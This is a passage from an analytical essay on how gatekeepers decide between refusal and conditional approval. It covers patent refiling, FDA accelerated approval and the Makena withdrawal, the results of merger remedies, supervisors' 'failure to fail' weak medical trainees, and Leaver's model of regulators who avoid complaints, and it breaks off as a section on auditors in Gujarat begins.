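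Many of the other applicants file again. After following applications all the way through, the patent law blog Written Description (2015) put the real abandonment rate at around 30%, depending on the technology. *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations* (Lemley and Moore, 2003) cites an earlier estimate that more than 85% of chains of related applications produce a patent. The office has also since come to allow a larger share of individual applications. *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026), which tracks current decisions rather than applications by filing date, reports an allowance rate of 75%.

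Some of these later successes are justified. An applicant may persuade the examiner that the rejection was wrong, or may narrow the patent's claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. Narrowing the claims is a real fix, because the applicant gets a smaller monopoly than the one the examiner refused.

But Lemley and Moore explain why persistence can also succeed without a fix. Even after a "final rejection", an applicant can file a continuation and restart the process, as often as he likes. The examiner earns credit for her first response to an application and for finally disposing of it, but not for the work in between. Rejecting a determined applicant doesn't make him go away, whereas granting the patent will probably end the matter. The applications that come back most often also tend to be long and complicated, so they are the ones she least wants to see again.

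Some commentators told Lemley and Moore that examiners might like continuations, since they already know the invention and can earn credit with less work. Lemley and Moore doubted this, because nearly two years may pass before the examiner sees the case again. Continuations took an average of 1.86 years from filing to grant, only slightly less than the 1.96 years for original applications.

Their account of the examiner's incentives is convincing, but it doesn't measure how many bad patents result. They found that patents based on continuations made up 23% of all patents issued from 1976 to 2000 and 52% of those that ended up in court. Mistakes in these patents are therefore likely to be expensive, but not necessarily more common, because owners also sue more often over valuable patents.

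*Promoting the Useful Arts*, Wasserman's (2019) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes a more direct test. She and the law professor Michael Frakes compared technologies in which applicants often refile with those in which they seldom do. When the patent office's backlog grew and money was short, it raised its grant rate more in the technologies with frequent refiling, where granting patents would save it the most future work. A general change in the quality of applications should have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. The study shows how the whole office behaved under pressure, rather than how individual examiners gave in to applicants, but it supports the idea that the prospect of endless refiling makes refusal less attractive.

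Repetition would favour weak candidates even if examiners never got tired. Suppose attempts are independent, and a good application has an 80% chance of success each time while a bad one has a 20% chance. After two attempts, 96% of good applications and 36% of bad ones have succeeded. After five, almost all the good ones have succeeded, but so have 67% of the bad ones. The second attempt corrects many false refusals, while later attempts mostly add false passes. This is a good argument for the rule at Leeds and Sheffield that a candidate can resubmit a thesis only once.

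Wasserman also recommends that the patent office limit repeat applications, which made up about 40% of filings in fiscal year 2016, up from 11% in 1980. She acknowledges that some applicants refile because they believe the examiner is wrong, and that drug companies often apply before clinical trials and need to refine their claims as results come in. Under a limit, an applicant who had run out of attempts could still appeal to the office's review board and then to the courts.

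## Whether the fixes are made and whether they work

A conditional pass is a good decision only if the fixes remove enough of the harm, and few institutions go back to check. Researchers have measured the results mainly for new drugs and mergers. The FDA may approve a drug on condition that the company does further studies, and competition authorities may allow a merger if the companies agree to sell part of the business or behave in certain ways. Some of these conditions have worked well, but others left most of the harm in place for years.

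### Makena and accelerated approval

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. The evidence came from a small study, according to Fortune (2023). The agency used accelerated approval, a route it created in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can use this route if it shows an effect on an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, even if it hasn't shown that patients live longer or feel better. It must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

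When a confirmatory trial shows that a drug doesn't work, it protects patients only if the FDA acts on the result, and with Makena this took years. The trial failed in 2019, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to Contemporary Pediatrics. In March 2023 the manufacturer, Covis Pharma, announced that it was voluntarily withdrawing the drug. The FDA still issued its own decision, ending the approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

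By then Makena had been approved for about 12 years, including more than three years after the failed trial. Its possible side effects include blood clots and depression, and FDA staff had concluded that an unconfirmed benefit did not justify such risks. Fortune reported that the agency had never before formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In earlier cases, companies had withdrawn their drugs once the FDA made clear that it would otherwise order them to.

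The longer the delay, the less harm the condition prevents. Suppose a useless drug would sell steadily for 15 years if nobody tested it again. If the FDA withdraws it after three years, it prevents 80% of the harm to patients, but if the FDA takes 12 years, it prevents only 20%. Under the previous section's decision rule, a fix that takes three years is worth relying on, but one that takes 12 seldom justifies approving the drug instead of refusing it.

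### How many promised studies companies finish

Makena's confirmatory trial did at least produce a result. According to agency figures in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026), 70% of the 1,636 open studies that the FDA had required were on schedule in fiscal year 2024. But a study can be on schedule and still far from finished, so tracking the requirements that the agency set in a single year is more useful. Of the 316 set in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 112 (35%) by fiscal 2024, and another 75 (24%) were delayed.

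Companies did better with studies they had agreed to without a legal obligation, completing 69 of the 100 from fiscal 2018. This doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than legal requirements, because the required studies include trials in children and confirmatory trials, which are probably harder to run.

An academic study of drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 gives a much more favourable picture. Companies had completed 76 of its 88 follow-up trials by the end of 2023, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*. Both figures can be correct, because the FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since fiscal 2018, so the study's 88 trials can be only a small part of the total. The FDA's count is therefore a better guide to how often companies meet the requirements, while the study shows that they can finish many conventional trials within a few years.

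Confirmatory trials are often late. HCPLive reported on an analysis of 177 trials that the FDA had required after accelerated approval. Of the 100 that companies had completed or were due to complete by September 2021, 54 were late. The median time to completion was 3.5 years.

Even the share of late trials may understate companies' delays, because the FDA negotiates the deadlines with them. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, argued that these deadlines are often too generous. The FDA gave the maker of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, nine years to complete its follow-up trial, and the trial would not have counted as delayed during that time.

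### How many early approvals turn out to help patients

Most of the evidence on accelerated approval concerns cancer drugs. Each approval covers one use of a drug, such as treating a particular type of lung cancer, so one drug can have several approvals. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed every cancer use that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* includes 46 uses with at least five years of follow-up. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, have the most recent data, but only for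 drugs approved based on trials without a comparison group.

| Study | Cancer uses | Status at | Converted to regular approval | Still awaiting a decision | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* | 46, approved 2013–2017 | Median of 6.3 years after approval | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, approved 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 61% | 20% | 18% |
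| Naci and colleagues | 90, approved 2012–2020 | November 2024 | 57% | 26% | 18% |
| Du and colleagues | 161, approved 1992–2025 without a comparison group | August 2025 | 44% | 42% | 14% |

The FDA has converted most of the older approvals, but conversion doesn't prove that a drug helps patients. Of the 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017, confirmatory trials had shown improved survival or quality of life for 20 and neither for 19, while seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46, so it converted at least nine without either benefit having been shown.

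Naci and colleagues looked only at survival and found a benefit for 27 of their 90 uses, no benefit for 30 and too little evidence to tell for the other 33. These figures probably understate how many of the drugs are useful. A drug that slows a tumour's growth may spare a patient some symptoms without extending her life. A trial can also fail to show a real gain in survival if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. Still, evidence of longer survival for only three uses in ten is disappointing after at least four years of follow-up.

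The FDA has become faster at withdrawing drugs that fail. HealthDay's *AACR* reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, though the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Patients still tend to wait longer for an answer about drugs that help them less. Among the approvals that the FDA converted to regular approval, Tibau and colleagues found a median wait of 2.2 years for drugs that extended survival and 3.7 years for the rest.

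The wait was also much shorter if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval. The median time to an outcome, including withdrawal, was 3.0 years in those cases and 6.0 years if the trial had not begun. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or start within a set period afterwards. The same law revised the procedure for withdrawing these approvals.

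The law should help, but it probably won't halve the wait. Companies may start trials early when they are confident in a drug or when patients are easy to recruit, and those trials would have finished sooner anyway. Also, 79% of the uses that the FDA later converted already had a trial running at the time of approval. The law can make the most difference to the remaining fifth, and to drugs whose makers would rather not learn whether they work.

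### Prices after mergers with remedies

When two competitors merge, customers have fewer alternatives and the merged company may be able to raise its prices. A US competition authority that expects this can sue to block the merger, but it usually negotiates a remedy instead. According to the economist John Kwoka in *Merger Remedies*, remedies settle nearly two thirds of problematic mergers in the US, and fewer than 10% go to litigation. The companies abandon the rest when they expect opposition. The European Commission resolves more than ten times as many harmful mergers through remedies as it prohibits.

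In the conference talk *Merger Remedies*, Kwoka (2016) asked whether remedies were a real alternative to refusal or just "soft enforcement". He collected about 50 studies of completed mergers, with about 120 results on the prices of individual products. Most such studies compare the price change after a merger with the change for similar products that the merger did not affect. If a remedy worked perfectly, the merger would cause no increase. The average increase was 7.1% where the authority had required a sale of assets, 16.0% where it had relied on promises about conduct, and 7.2% for all mergers. Kwoka concluded that the authorities should prohibit more mergers.

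Even if these averages are accurate, the asset sales may have helped. Authorities demand remedies for the mergers that worry them most, so prices might have risen by far more than 7% without the sales.

Vita and Osinski disputed Kwoka's averages in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Both were economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies Kwoka was criticising, though they wrote in their own names. They objected that he had included very old cases and some that other agencies had handled, and that he had not calculated how uncertain his averages were. He had also counted every estimate equally, whereas the standard method gives more weight to more precise ones.

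Kwoka replied that the standard method was not feasible for studies of this kind. He admitted one mistaken entry and said that removing it reduced the average increase after asset sales from 7.0% to 5.6%, which was still far from zero. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, answered that nobody could know whether either figure differed from zero without a measure of its uncertainty. He also quoted the textbook that Kwoka said he had followed, which recommends the weighting that Kwoka had called infeasible.

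Vita's argument is stronger. Kwoka's findings on remedies rested on six mergers with asset sales and four with conduct promises, and he conceded that three of the ten did not test the remedy. Seven cases are too few to establish whether American remedies generally work, or that asset sales outperform conduct promises by nine percentage points.

European evidence is more encouraging. Kwoka reported in his talk that researchers at the University of East Anglia had applied his method to 27 EU mergers. Prices rose by an average of 0.6% after mergers with remedies and 5.1% after mergers that the authorities cleared without conditions. This sample is also small, but it suggests that an authority can be too lenient by asking for too few fixes as well as by accepting poor ones.

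The FTC reviewed the merger remedies it ordered from 2006 to 2012 and reported that every sale of an ongoing business succeeded (FTC, 2017). Sales of more limited packages of assets "fared less well", though most succeeded. Remedies for vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of production, such as a manufacturer and its supplier, also achieved their goals.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out that about 20% of the orders the FTC examined as case studies had failed to maintain or restore competition, a substantial rate for an agency assessing its own work. The review period also ended before two conspicuous failures. In 2013 the FTC let the car rental company Hertz buy a rival, and in 2015 it let the supermarket chain Albertsons buy Safeway on condition that 168 stores were sold. In each case, a buyer of the divested assets was bankrupt within a year.

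### Why selling a business works better than a promise

Kwoka's explanation for the difference between remedies doesn't depend on his disputed averages. Suppose the only two supermarkets in a town want to merge. If the authority makes them sell one to an independent owner, the town still has two competitors. The new owner makes more money by attracting the other supermarket's customers, so she has reason to keep her prices down, and the authority doesn't need to watch her after the sale.

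Suppose the authority instead lets one company keep both shops in return for a promise not to raise prices. Keeping that promise costs the company money. It can technically keep the promise and still save money by cutting staff, closing earlier or stocking cheaper goods. The authority would have to anticipate each of these in its rules and then notice when they happened, but the company knows far more about its shops.

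The sale has to include everything the buyer needs to compete. An ongoing business comes with staff, suppliers and customers, and its accounts show that it can survive. The buyer of a package of selected assets has to supply whatever is missing. An earlier FTC study, from 1999, found that the divested assets were still in the market in 75% of cases, and it attributed the failures mainly to incomplete packages and buyers who weren't capable enough.

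Sometimes the companies have no suitable business to sell. Two airlines, for example, may compete on only a few routes, and a buyer couldn't run one of those routes at a reasonable cost without the rest of the network. The authority then has to choose between a promise, a refusal and an unconditional pass. Kwoka thinks promises are more likely to work when the product is simple and standardised, the company keeps the relevant units separate, an outside monitor checks on them and the technology doesn't change too quickly. Safeguards added to AI models can't easily meet the last condition.

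### What refusal and delay cost

Waiting for the confirmatory trial of Makena would have spared many women a useless drug. But if the FDA had made every company wait for such a trial, patients would also have gone without drugs that worked. According to Tibau and colleagues, accelerated approval has brought important drugs to market about three years earlier than the traditional route.

Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life older Americans gained from this early access. They combined survival results from trials with records of how many people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, took each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval. About 179,000 people received early access to the 90 cancer uses, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. Those years would have been lost if the FDA had refused all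 90 uses until the confirmatory trials were complete.

Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained, while 41 produced no gain and four shortened lives. Melanoma patients gained about 19 months on average, and breast cancer patients about 19 days. About 30,000 of the 179,000 people took drugs for uses that the companies or the FDA later withdrew.

Early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American health economists commonly treat $100,000 to $150,000 per year as reasonable. Uses that were later withdrawn account for only $2.9 billion of this, so removing failed drugs faster would not have avoided most of the cost. Medicare spent $11.9 billion on uses with no survival benefit, and the FDA had converted many of these to regular approval.

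The estimate of years gained may be too high because the researchers counted the whole period before conversion as time saved by accelerated approval. A company that couldn't sell its drug until the trial was complete would have had more reason to finish quickly. When the researchers limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained. They also assumed no gain from drugs without survival data, which would make the estimate too low if some of these drugs work. Neither problem changes the main conclusion that a blanket refusal would have led to many deaths, mostly by delaying a handful of excellent drugs that the FDA could not have identified with certainty beforehand.

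The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work through luck. Lowering this limit lets fewer useless drugs pass, but a trial of the same size will then miss more drugs that work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases, weighing the two errors using the death and disability that each disease causes.

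For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was about 25%, ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1% and 2%, stricter than the convention. A single standard therefore produces too many false refusals for some diseases and too many false passes for others. The exact figures depend on how many of the drugs in trials work, and that number could change with the standard. Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval implies that a more lenient regulator would attract weaker candidates.

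### When a conditional pass is the better decision

A conditional pass works only if the condition addresses the fault that made the gatekeeper hesitate. The FDA doesn't always insist on this. *Study* (Craven, 2023) found that 21 of the 210 drugs approved from 2018 to 2021 had missed a main goal in at least one important trial. The agency required or requested a later study of that goal or a related one for only seven of the 21. In many of the other cases a second trial had succeeded, so a further study may have been unnecessary, but five of the 21 approvals were based on a single trial.

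Gatekeepers should test a fix before approval whenever they can. A car inspector can check the new brakes before the owner drives away, and a competition authority can check whether the proposed buyer of 168 supermarkets has the money and experience to run them. Waiting for a drug company to finish its confirmatory trial would defeat the purpose of accelerated approval, but the company can have the trial designed, funded and recruiting patients before approval, so that the FDA relies less on a promise.

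Someone other than the candidate also needs to check the result, using a measure that could reveal a failure. The FDA is independent of the drug companies, but it has often used weak measures. It based 29 of 48 recent conversions of cancer drugs from accelerated to regular approval on indirect measures, most often the time before the cancer grew or spread. If a drug won accelerated approval because it shrank tumours, evidence that it delays their growth is reassuring but doesn't show that patients live longer. Edward Cliff, who presented the research on these conversions, pointed out in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that conversion is the FDA's best opportunity to demand evidence of longer survival, because the agency gives up much of its leverage afterwards.

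Finally, failure has to lead to withdrawal. Makena's manufacturer could keep selling the drug while it contested the FDA's proposal, so it had little reason to hurry. An approval that expired on a set date unless the trial had succeeded would give the manufacturer a reason to hurry. It would also remove some good drugs whose trials were slow for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, such as a shortage of patients, so the FDA would need the power to grant extensions.

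Withdrawing an approval can only prevent future harm. It doesn't help a woman who has already had a blood clot, and a merger is hard to undo after the companies have spent years combining their staff and computer systems. If a failed fix would cause severe harm before anyone could reverse the approval, the gatekeeper should refuse until it has seen the fix work.

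## What refusing costs the assessor

The decision rules in the earlier sections covered harm to patients, customers and candidates, but refusing can also harm the assessor. A hospital supervisor can have good reason to pass a trainee doctor even when she believes she should fail him. If she fails him, she may spend months gathering evidence and defending herself, whereas if she passes him, he moves to another department and she may never hear of him again.

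Researchers have studied this most closely in medical and nursing education, where they use "failure to fail" to describe a supervisor passing a trainee whose work he judges unsatisfactory. Trainees work on wards and in clinics for weeks or months at a time, and the people who teach them usually grade them too.

### The steps to a failing grade

A supervisor has to trust her doubts about a trainee before she can act on them, but she can pass the trainee without ever becoming certain. For *The shift from disbelieving underperformance to recognising failure*, Gingerich, Sebok-Syer and colleagues interviewed 42 physicians and surgeons in British Columbia about their weakest trainees. Many at first did not believe what they saw. One talked to a trainee after each early incident but wrote little down, because no incident seemed serious enough for a formal assessment. Supervisors became certain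 only when failures piled up, when the trainee made one shocking mistake, or when an outsider pointed out a problem they had overlooked.

She then needs documented evidence, which a pass would not require, and by this time the early incidents may be hard to prove. Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005), in *Failure to Fail*, interviewed 21 supervisors at the University of Ottawa, most of whom were confident that they could recognise a poor trainee. The obstacle they mentioned most often was that they had kept no record of the trainee's daily work. Many also didn't know what to record. They realised that calling someone lazy and irresponsible would not justify a failing grade, but they weren't sure what would.

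Supervisors who doubt a trainee also ask their colleagues about him. One told Dudek and colleagues that it would be easy to stick to a failing grade if others had noticed problems, but nerve-racking to fail a resident (a doctor in specialist training) whom everyone else admired. A weak trainee can therefore keep passing for years. If three supervisors pass him despite private doubts, the fourth will hear only that he has passed three times.

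An assessor who refuses then has to tell the trainee. *‘Failure to fail’* (Mak‐van der Vossen, 2018) links supervisors' reluctance to the "MUM effect", people's general preference for keeping quiet about bad news. In *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* (Scarff and colleagues, 2023), Australian dermatology supervisors rated their discomfort with 20 tasks from 1 to 5. The average was 1.2 for giving feedback to a trainee who was doing well and 3.7, the highest of all, for warning a trainee that they would support his removal unless he improved. *Assessors’ Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students* (Taylor and Hambridge, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports that nursing supervisors often know about a student's family, money troubles or visa, and that some students answer criticism with complaints or abuse.

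A failing trainee also needs extra teaching. The Ottawa supervisors tended to assume that they had to arrange it themselves, and some hesitated to fail anyone they couldn't help. Dudek and colleagues thought this assumption was sometimes wrong, since the director of the training programme could take over. Nurses who supervise a struggling student have more meetings, action plans and forms to deal with, and Taylor and Hambridge found that they often did the paperwork at home, without extra pay. A nurse who passes the student leaves this work to the next supervisor.

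Finally, the trainee can appeal. One Ottawa supervisor described a resident who went through five levels of appeal over a couple of years. Every level upheld the failing grade, but "the experience was awful". Many of the supervisors had received legal threats. Only one said the threats now stopped them from failing trainees, and the others minded the lost time more.

A supervisor who has kept good records has a fair chance of winning if a resident challenges a dismissal. *Dutch dismissal practices*, a study of 70 residents who appealed against dismissal between 2011 and 2020, explains that the national appeals board checks whether the programme reached its decision carefully, not whether the resident is suited to the profession. Programmes gave a compelling reason, such as danger to patients, in 15 cases, and the board accepted it in 12. The board upheld more dismissals in general practice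 and nursing-home medicine than in hospital specialties, perhaps because the general practice and nursing-home programmes had documented residents' shortcomings more precisely. *Appeals Court Hands Medical School a Win*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a US federal court that sided with a medical school because the school had given a resident formal warnings before dismissing her.

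However, these boards and courts review only refusals. Nobody appeals against a pass, so a supervisor who passes a trainee never has to show that she decided carefully.

The obstacles to failing a trainee do protect some good ones. Gingerich and colleagues found that once supervisors had decided a trainee should fail, they were often angry and very sure of themselves. They watched the trainee more closely, which made him nervous, and they could overlook his improvement. One programme director had sent residents to another province so that surgeons who didn't know their history could assess them fairly. If failing a trainee took no effort, supervisors would probably fail more who deserved to pass.

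### How often supervisors pass trainees they would fail

In *The failure to fail underperforming trainees in health professions education*, Yepes-Rios, Dudek and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed 28 articles on medicine, nursing and dentistry. They selected these from 5,330 articles found by searching three databases for work published from January 2005 to January 2015. They sorted the barriers to failing a trainee into six groups: the assessor's professional concerns, her personal concerns, concerns about the trainee, poor training and assessment forms, the institution's culture, and the remedial help available. Three things made failing someone easier: a sense of duty to patients and the profession, support from the institution, and opportunities for the student afterwards. The last fits the earlier decision rule, because a mistaken fail does less harm if the student gets another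 chance.

The review explains why supervisors hold back, but not how often they do. Scarff and colleagues asked the dermatologists about this in 2016, and 61 of the 135 they invited replied. Of the 48 who answered the question, six (12.5%) admitted failing to fail a trainee in the past year. Eight of 45 admitted giving a higher grade than the trainee deserved. With so few answers, the true share who would admit to failing to fail could be anywhere from about 6% to 25% through chance alone. The six reported more discomfort with assessment than the others, averaging 3.4 compared with 2.4. Discomfort may well have made them lenient, but having recently avoided a hard decision may also have made them remember such situations as more uncomfortable.

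Daly, Lucas and Wilkinson surveyed supervisors of specialist physicians in training. Of the 663 who took part, 373 commented on a statement about failing to fail trainees. Some came across as confident in dealing with weak trainees, some as conflicted and others as avoidant. Supervisors also blamed the system for not following trainees over time and for producing poor information about them. Daly and colleagues describe a three-way tension between learning, judgement and workforce. A hospital that needs a trainee to treat patients next month has its own reason to keep him.

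*Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students* reports similar results from a 2026 survey of 33 teachers in Pakistan, 85% of whom said that students who performed poorly still passed. They most often blamed uncertainty within the institution (39%) and social pressure (27%), while 12% mentioned pity. The researchers recruited through WhatsApp groups, so teachers already worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Taylor and Hambridge cite an Australian survey of 149 nursing assessors, in which nearly a quarter had sometimes or often given a student the benefit of the doubt. About 12% passed underperforming students in their first year, but only 1.3% did so in the final year. Greater leniency in the first year is reasonable if later assessors catch the weak students, though those assessors may be reassured by the earlier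 passes.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Supervisors may hide decisions they are ashamed of, or the most frustrated may be the most likely to answer. Supervisors can also be wrong that a trainee should have failed.

Two studies avoid some of these problems. Scarff and colleagues cite a simulation in which 17.7% of assessors passed a trainee whose performance experts considered clearly unsatisfactory. The assessors didn't know the trainee and didn't have to tell him the result, so fear of confrontation can't easily explain why they passed him. Some failure to fail is probably poor judgement rather than reluctance. The other study, by Swails and colleagues, found that low evaluations had become rarer over 15 years and that junior staff gave fewer of them than senior staff. Rudland and Rennie point out in *Failure to fail* (2022) that clearer goals and earlier feedback may have helped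 more students reach the standard.

American residency programmes dismissed 298 residents, or 0.2%, in 2023–2024, according to the American Medical Association's *Can physicians get fired or dismissed from residency training?* Residents have already got into medical school and graduated, so the rate would be low even if supervisors never hesitated to dismiss anyone.

### Warning signs in the records of disciplined doctors

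Failure to fail would do little harm if weak trainees improved on their own after passing. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005) looked for warning signs in the student files of 235 doctors whom American state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They compared these doctors with 469 others from the same three medical schools and roughly the same graduation years who had no disciplinary record. The people gathering the data from the files didn't know which doctors had been disciplined.

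Unprofessional behaviour appeared in the files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After adjusting for sex, admission test scores, failed courses and specialty, the researchers found that such behaviour tripled the odds of later discipline. The strongest sign was severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinics, which appeared in the files of 20 of the 235 disciplined doctors and four of the 469 others.

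This is a case-control study, which starts from an outcome and looks back for possible causes. The design suits rare events, because researchers don't have to follow thousands of students for decades to find a few hundred disciplined doctors. It can show that a warning sign is more common among doctors who are later disciplined, but not directly what share of students with the sign will be disciplined, because the researchers chose how many disciplined doctors to include.

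Suppose that boards eventually discipline 2% of doctors, or 200 of every 10,000 graduates. At the rates in the study, 78 of the 200 would have behaved unprofessionally as students, but so would about 1,880 of the other 9,800. If a school refused every student who behaved unprofessionally, only 4% of those it refused would otherwise have been disciplined, or one for every 24 who would not. Among severely irresponsible students the share is about 17%, though this estimate depends on just four doctors in the comparison group. If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false refusal, as in the earlier example, refusing a group of students is worthwhile when more than 10% of them would be disciplined. On these assumptions, a school without conditional passes should refuse severely irresponsible students and pass most of the others.

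The study also doesn't prove that supervisors passed students they should have failed. All 704 doctors had graduated, so the study can't compare them with students the schools refused. The negative comments came from the schools' own files, so somebody had noticed a problem and recorded it. If other supervisors kept similar concerns to themselves, the files would understate how well student behaviour predicts later discipline.

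### Leaver's model of regulators who avoid complaints

Other officials face the same imbalance, where someone will contest a refusal but nobody will contest a pass. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models regulators who want to do a good job but also to avoid public criticism. The "squawk" is an interest group's complaint when a decision goes against it.

The main example is an American public utility commission, which controls what an electricity company may charge. If the company's costs have fallen, the regulator should open a review and cut its prices; otherwise, a review is a mistake. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an estimate, and some regulators estimate better than others. Each regulator knows how able she is, but her colleagues and future employers have to judge her ability from what they see. If she opens a review wrongly, the company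 publicises her mistake, but if she wrongly does nothing, it keeps quiet and goes on charging the higher prices.

Suppose that half of regulators are able and correctly estimate whether costs are low or high 90% of the time, while the weaker half are correct 60% of the time. Low and high costs are equally likely. If every regulator opens a review when she thinks costs are low and otherwise does nothing, outsiders learn nothing about the ability of a regulator who does nothing, and they put the chance that she is able at 50%. A correct review raises this to 60%, and a mistaken one lowers it to 20%. A weaker regulator who thinks costs are low will be right 60% of the time, so a review would leave her at 44% on average, and she looks better if she does nothing. An able regulator would average 56%, so she opens the review.

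If reputation matters enough to them, the weaker regulators will therefore sometimes do nothing when they believe they should act. They won't always do nothing, because outsiders would then assume that anyone who opened a review was an able regulator, and the weaker ones would want to open reviews again. With these numbers, even weaker regulators who cared almost only about reputation would hold back only about 13% of the time. The bias disappears if the company publicises both kinds of mistake, or neither. It reverses if a critic publicises only the mistakes that favour the company.

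A trainee who appeals against a fail but not a pass is like the company in the model. The model also fits the finding that junior staff, who are probably less sure of their judgement, give fewer low evaluations. But able regulators in the model welcome scrutiny because it usually proves them right, whereas the Ottawa supervisor whose decision survived five levels of appeal did not. An appeal takes up time whether or not the supervisor wins, so even supervisors with good judgement have a reason to avoid failing trainees.

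Leaver tested the model against the rival theory that companies buy regulators' favour. The model predicts that commissioners with short terms will open fewer reviews when costs are falling, because they will soon need a good reputation elsewhere. The rival theory predicts fewer reviews from commissioners with long terms, because the company has time to build a corrupt relationship with them.

The working-paper version, Leaver (2007), uses data on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Moving from five-year to six-year terms went with a rise of about six percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. An extra year also went with prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which would save a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year about $7. (Leaver's own figure of $20 assumes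 roughly three times as much electricity.)

These results contradict the bribery theory, but they are weaker evidence for the reputation model. The records don't consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, and companies ask for reviews to raise their prices. Leaver controlled for factors that might lead a company to ask, but the count still includes both kinds of review. Only five states changed their terms during the period, so much of the evidence comes from comparing states that may differ in other ways.

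### When blame favours refusal

Drug reviewers seem to face the opposite pressure. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, doctors can identify the injured patients, and everyone knows which agency approved it. If the FDA delays a good drug, some patients die who would otherwise have lived, but nobody can identify them. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal, but a reviewer can't expect similar recognition for approving a good drug a year sooner.

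In Leaver's model, a complaint hurts the regulator only if it reveals a mistake. Drug companies complain about refusals, as electricity companies do about price cuts, but they would usually need another trial to prove that a refused drug works, whereas a failed trainee can point to a missing document straight away.

The FDA's high refusal rate at first review is consistent with this pressure. But companies can apply again, and the agency's standard is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, so we can't tell from the record how much of its caution comes from fear of blame.

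An assessor may be too lenient or too strict, depending on how likely she is to be blamed for a false pass. Suppose that refusing a candidate takes her 40 hours of work, and that she would give up 1,000 hours to avoid public blame for a false pass. If others would trace a false pass to her only 5% of the time, the expected blame for passing a bad candidate is as bad for her as losing 50 hours. If she considered only her own interests, she would refuse only candidates who were at least 80% likely to be bad. If others would trace it to her 90% of the time, she would refuse anyone with more than about a 4% chance of being bad. Compared with the 10% threshold from the earlier example, she is far too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

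Clinical supervisors usually risk more blame for failing a trainee than for passing a weak one, because a trainee has many supervisors and his mistakes may come to light years later in another hospital. An employee who objects to the release of an AI model may be in a similar position if colleagues notice the delay at once and any harm would be hard to trace to the release. Gatekeepers risk less blame by refusing when a false pass would cause visible harm that others can trace to them, and when the refused candidate can't show that the refusal was wrong.

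The pressure on a gatekeeper can also change. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They could name friends who were dying during the wait, which made the harm of delay harder to ignore. Four years later, the agency created accelerated approval, partly in response to this pressure.

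## Who pays, chooses or employs the gatekeeper

A gatekeeper has another reason to avoid refusing a candidate who pays her, employs her or can replace her. The GAO's investigators picked Coast IRB partly because it seemed to require less paperwork, and a real company with a weak study could have picked it for the same reason. Companies also hire the accountants who audit their books and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

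The best evidence on how this affects decisions comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting plants.

### How auditors in Gujarat hid pollution

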